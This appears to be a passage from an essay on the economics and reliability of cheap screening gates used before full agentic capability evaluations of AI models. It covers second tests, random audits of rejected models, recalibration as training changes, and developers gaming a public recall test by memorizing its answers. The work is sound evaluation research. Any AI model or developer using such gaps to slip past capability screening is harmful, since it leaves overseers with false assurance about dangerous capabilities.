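An evaluator can recover some of the missed models by giving every rejected model another cheap test. Suppose the 40 rejected models each attempt 50 simple tool calls, which costs $16 in total at the $0.008 per call in Song and colleagues' table. Suppose three of the four capable models and six of the others pass, and all nine go on to the full evaluation.

The gate now rejects 31 models, one of which is capable. The saving falls from $23,700 to about $18,300, but the break-even loss rises from $5,900 to $18,300. Adding the second test is worthwhile if missing a capable model costs more than about $1,800.

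The improvement depends on the two tests producing different errors. A second set of obscure questions would reject mostly the same models. Tool calls require a model to understand a request and fill in a form, so a capable agent that recalls little has a good chance of passing a tool-call test. When a model fails every call, the evaluator should check that the software is reading its output correctly before rejecting the model.

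The evaluator must also reject only the models that fail both tests. Rejecting every model that fails either test would wrongly reject a larger number of capable models than using the recall test alone.

Fifteen real agentic tasks would be a stronger second test. At $1.19 a task, running all 40 rejected models on them would cost about $714.

### Auditing the rejections

The evaluator can discover false rejections only by running the agentic evaluation on some rejected models. Picking them at random matters, because an evaluator who checks only the promising ones can't estimate how many of the rest were wrongly rejected.

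Suppose the evaluator audits the gate by giving ten of the 40 rejected models the full test, at a cost of $5,950. There is a 70% chance that the ten include at least one of the four capable models. If all ten fail, the evaluator still can't rule out that about a quarter of the gate's rejections are wrong. To bring that upper limit below 5%, the evaluator would have to audit 59 rejected models and find that all of them fail. At ten audits for every 100 models screened, that would require screening about 600 models.

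On average, ten random audits recover one capable model and cost $5,950 in total. This is almost exactly the loss per missed capable model at which the gate stops saving money. So if the gate is worth using, random audits cost more than the models they recover are worth, and the evaluator pays the difference to check whether the gate still works.

Every model covered by OpenAI's framework first takes automated tests with "indicative thresholds". More expensive investigations called deep dives then serve as something like an audit, providing evidence to validate the automated results. But if a model stays below the thresholds, OpenAI's safety group may recommend no further action. To detect false rejections, some deep dives would have to examine models that stayed below the thresholds.

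### When models change

A gate can get worse even if its costs and the number of models it rejects stay the same. Suppose better agentic training turns ten of the 60 failing models into capable agents without improving their recall, and the gate was already rejecting six of them. The gate still rejects 40 models and saves $23,700, but ten of those rejections are now wrong, up from four. The break-even loss therefore falls from $5,900 to $2,370. The evaluator would notice the change only through an audit.

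A recall gate needs to be recalibrated regularly with new models. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* found that its own predictions depend on how recent the known models are and on whether similar ones are available. The new data must include results from audits of rejected models, because an evaluator can't tell from admitted models alone how a lower cut-off would perform.

The safety policies suggest when to repeat the work. METR's template requires another full evaluation at least every six months once a model has crossed a cut-off, and for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated. Microsoft's policy, as quoted by METR, calls for repeating its cheap tests at least every six months because fine-tuning and new tools can improve a model after release. A new method of agentic training would be another good reason to recalibrate a recall gate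 early.

#### Training to the gate

Developers may also train their models to pass the gate. shash42, in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, argues that people eventually find the simplest way to raise a benchmark score, which often doesn't require the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. For a public recall test, the simplest way is to memorize the answers. If the developers of all 36 correctly rejected models did this and the other models stayed the same, the gate would reject only four models, all of them capable. The full test would still catch the 36 weak models, but the gate would save only $2,280. Keeping the questions private and replacing them regularly would make the answers much harder to memorize.
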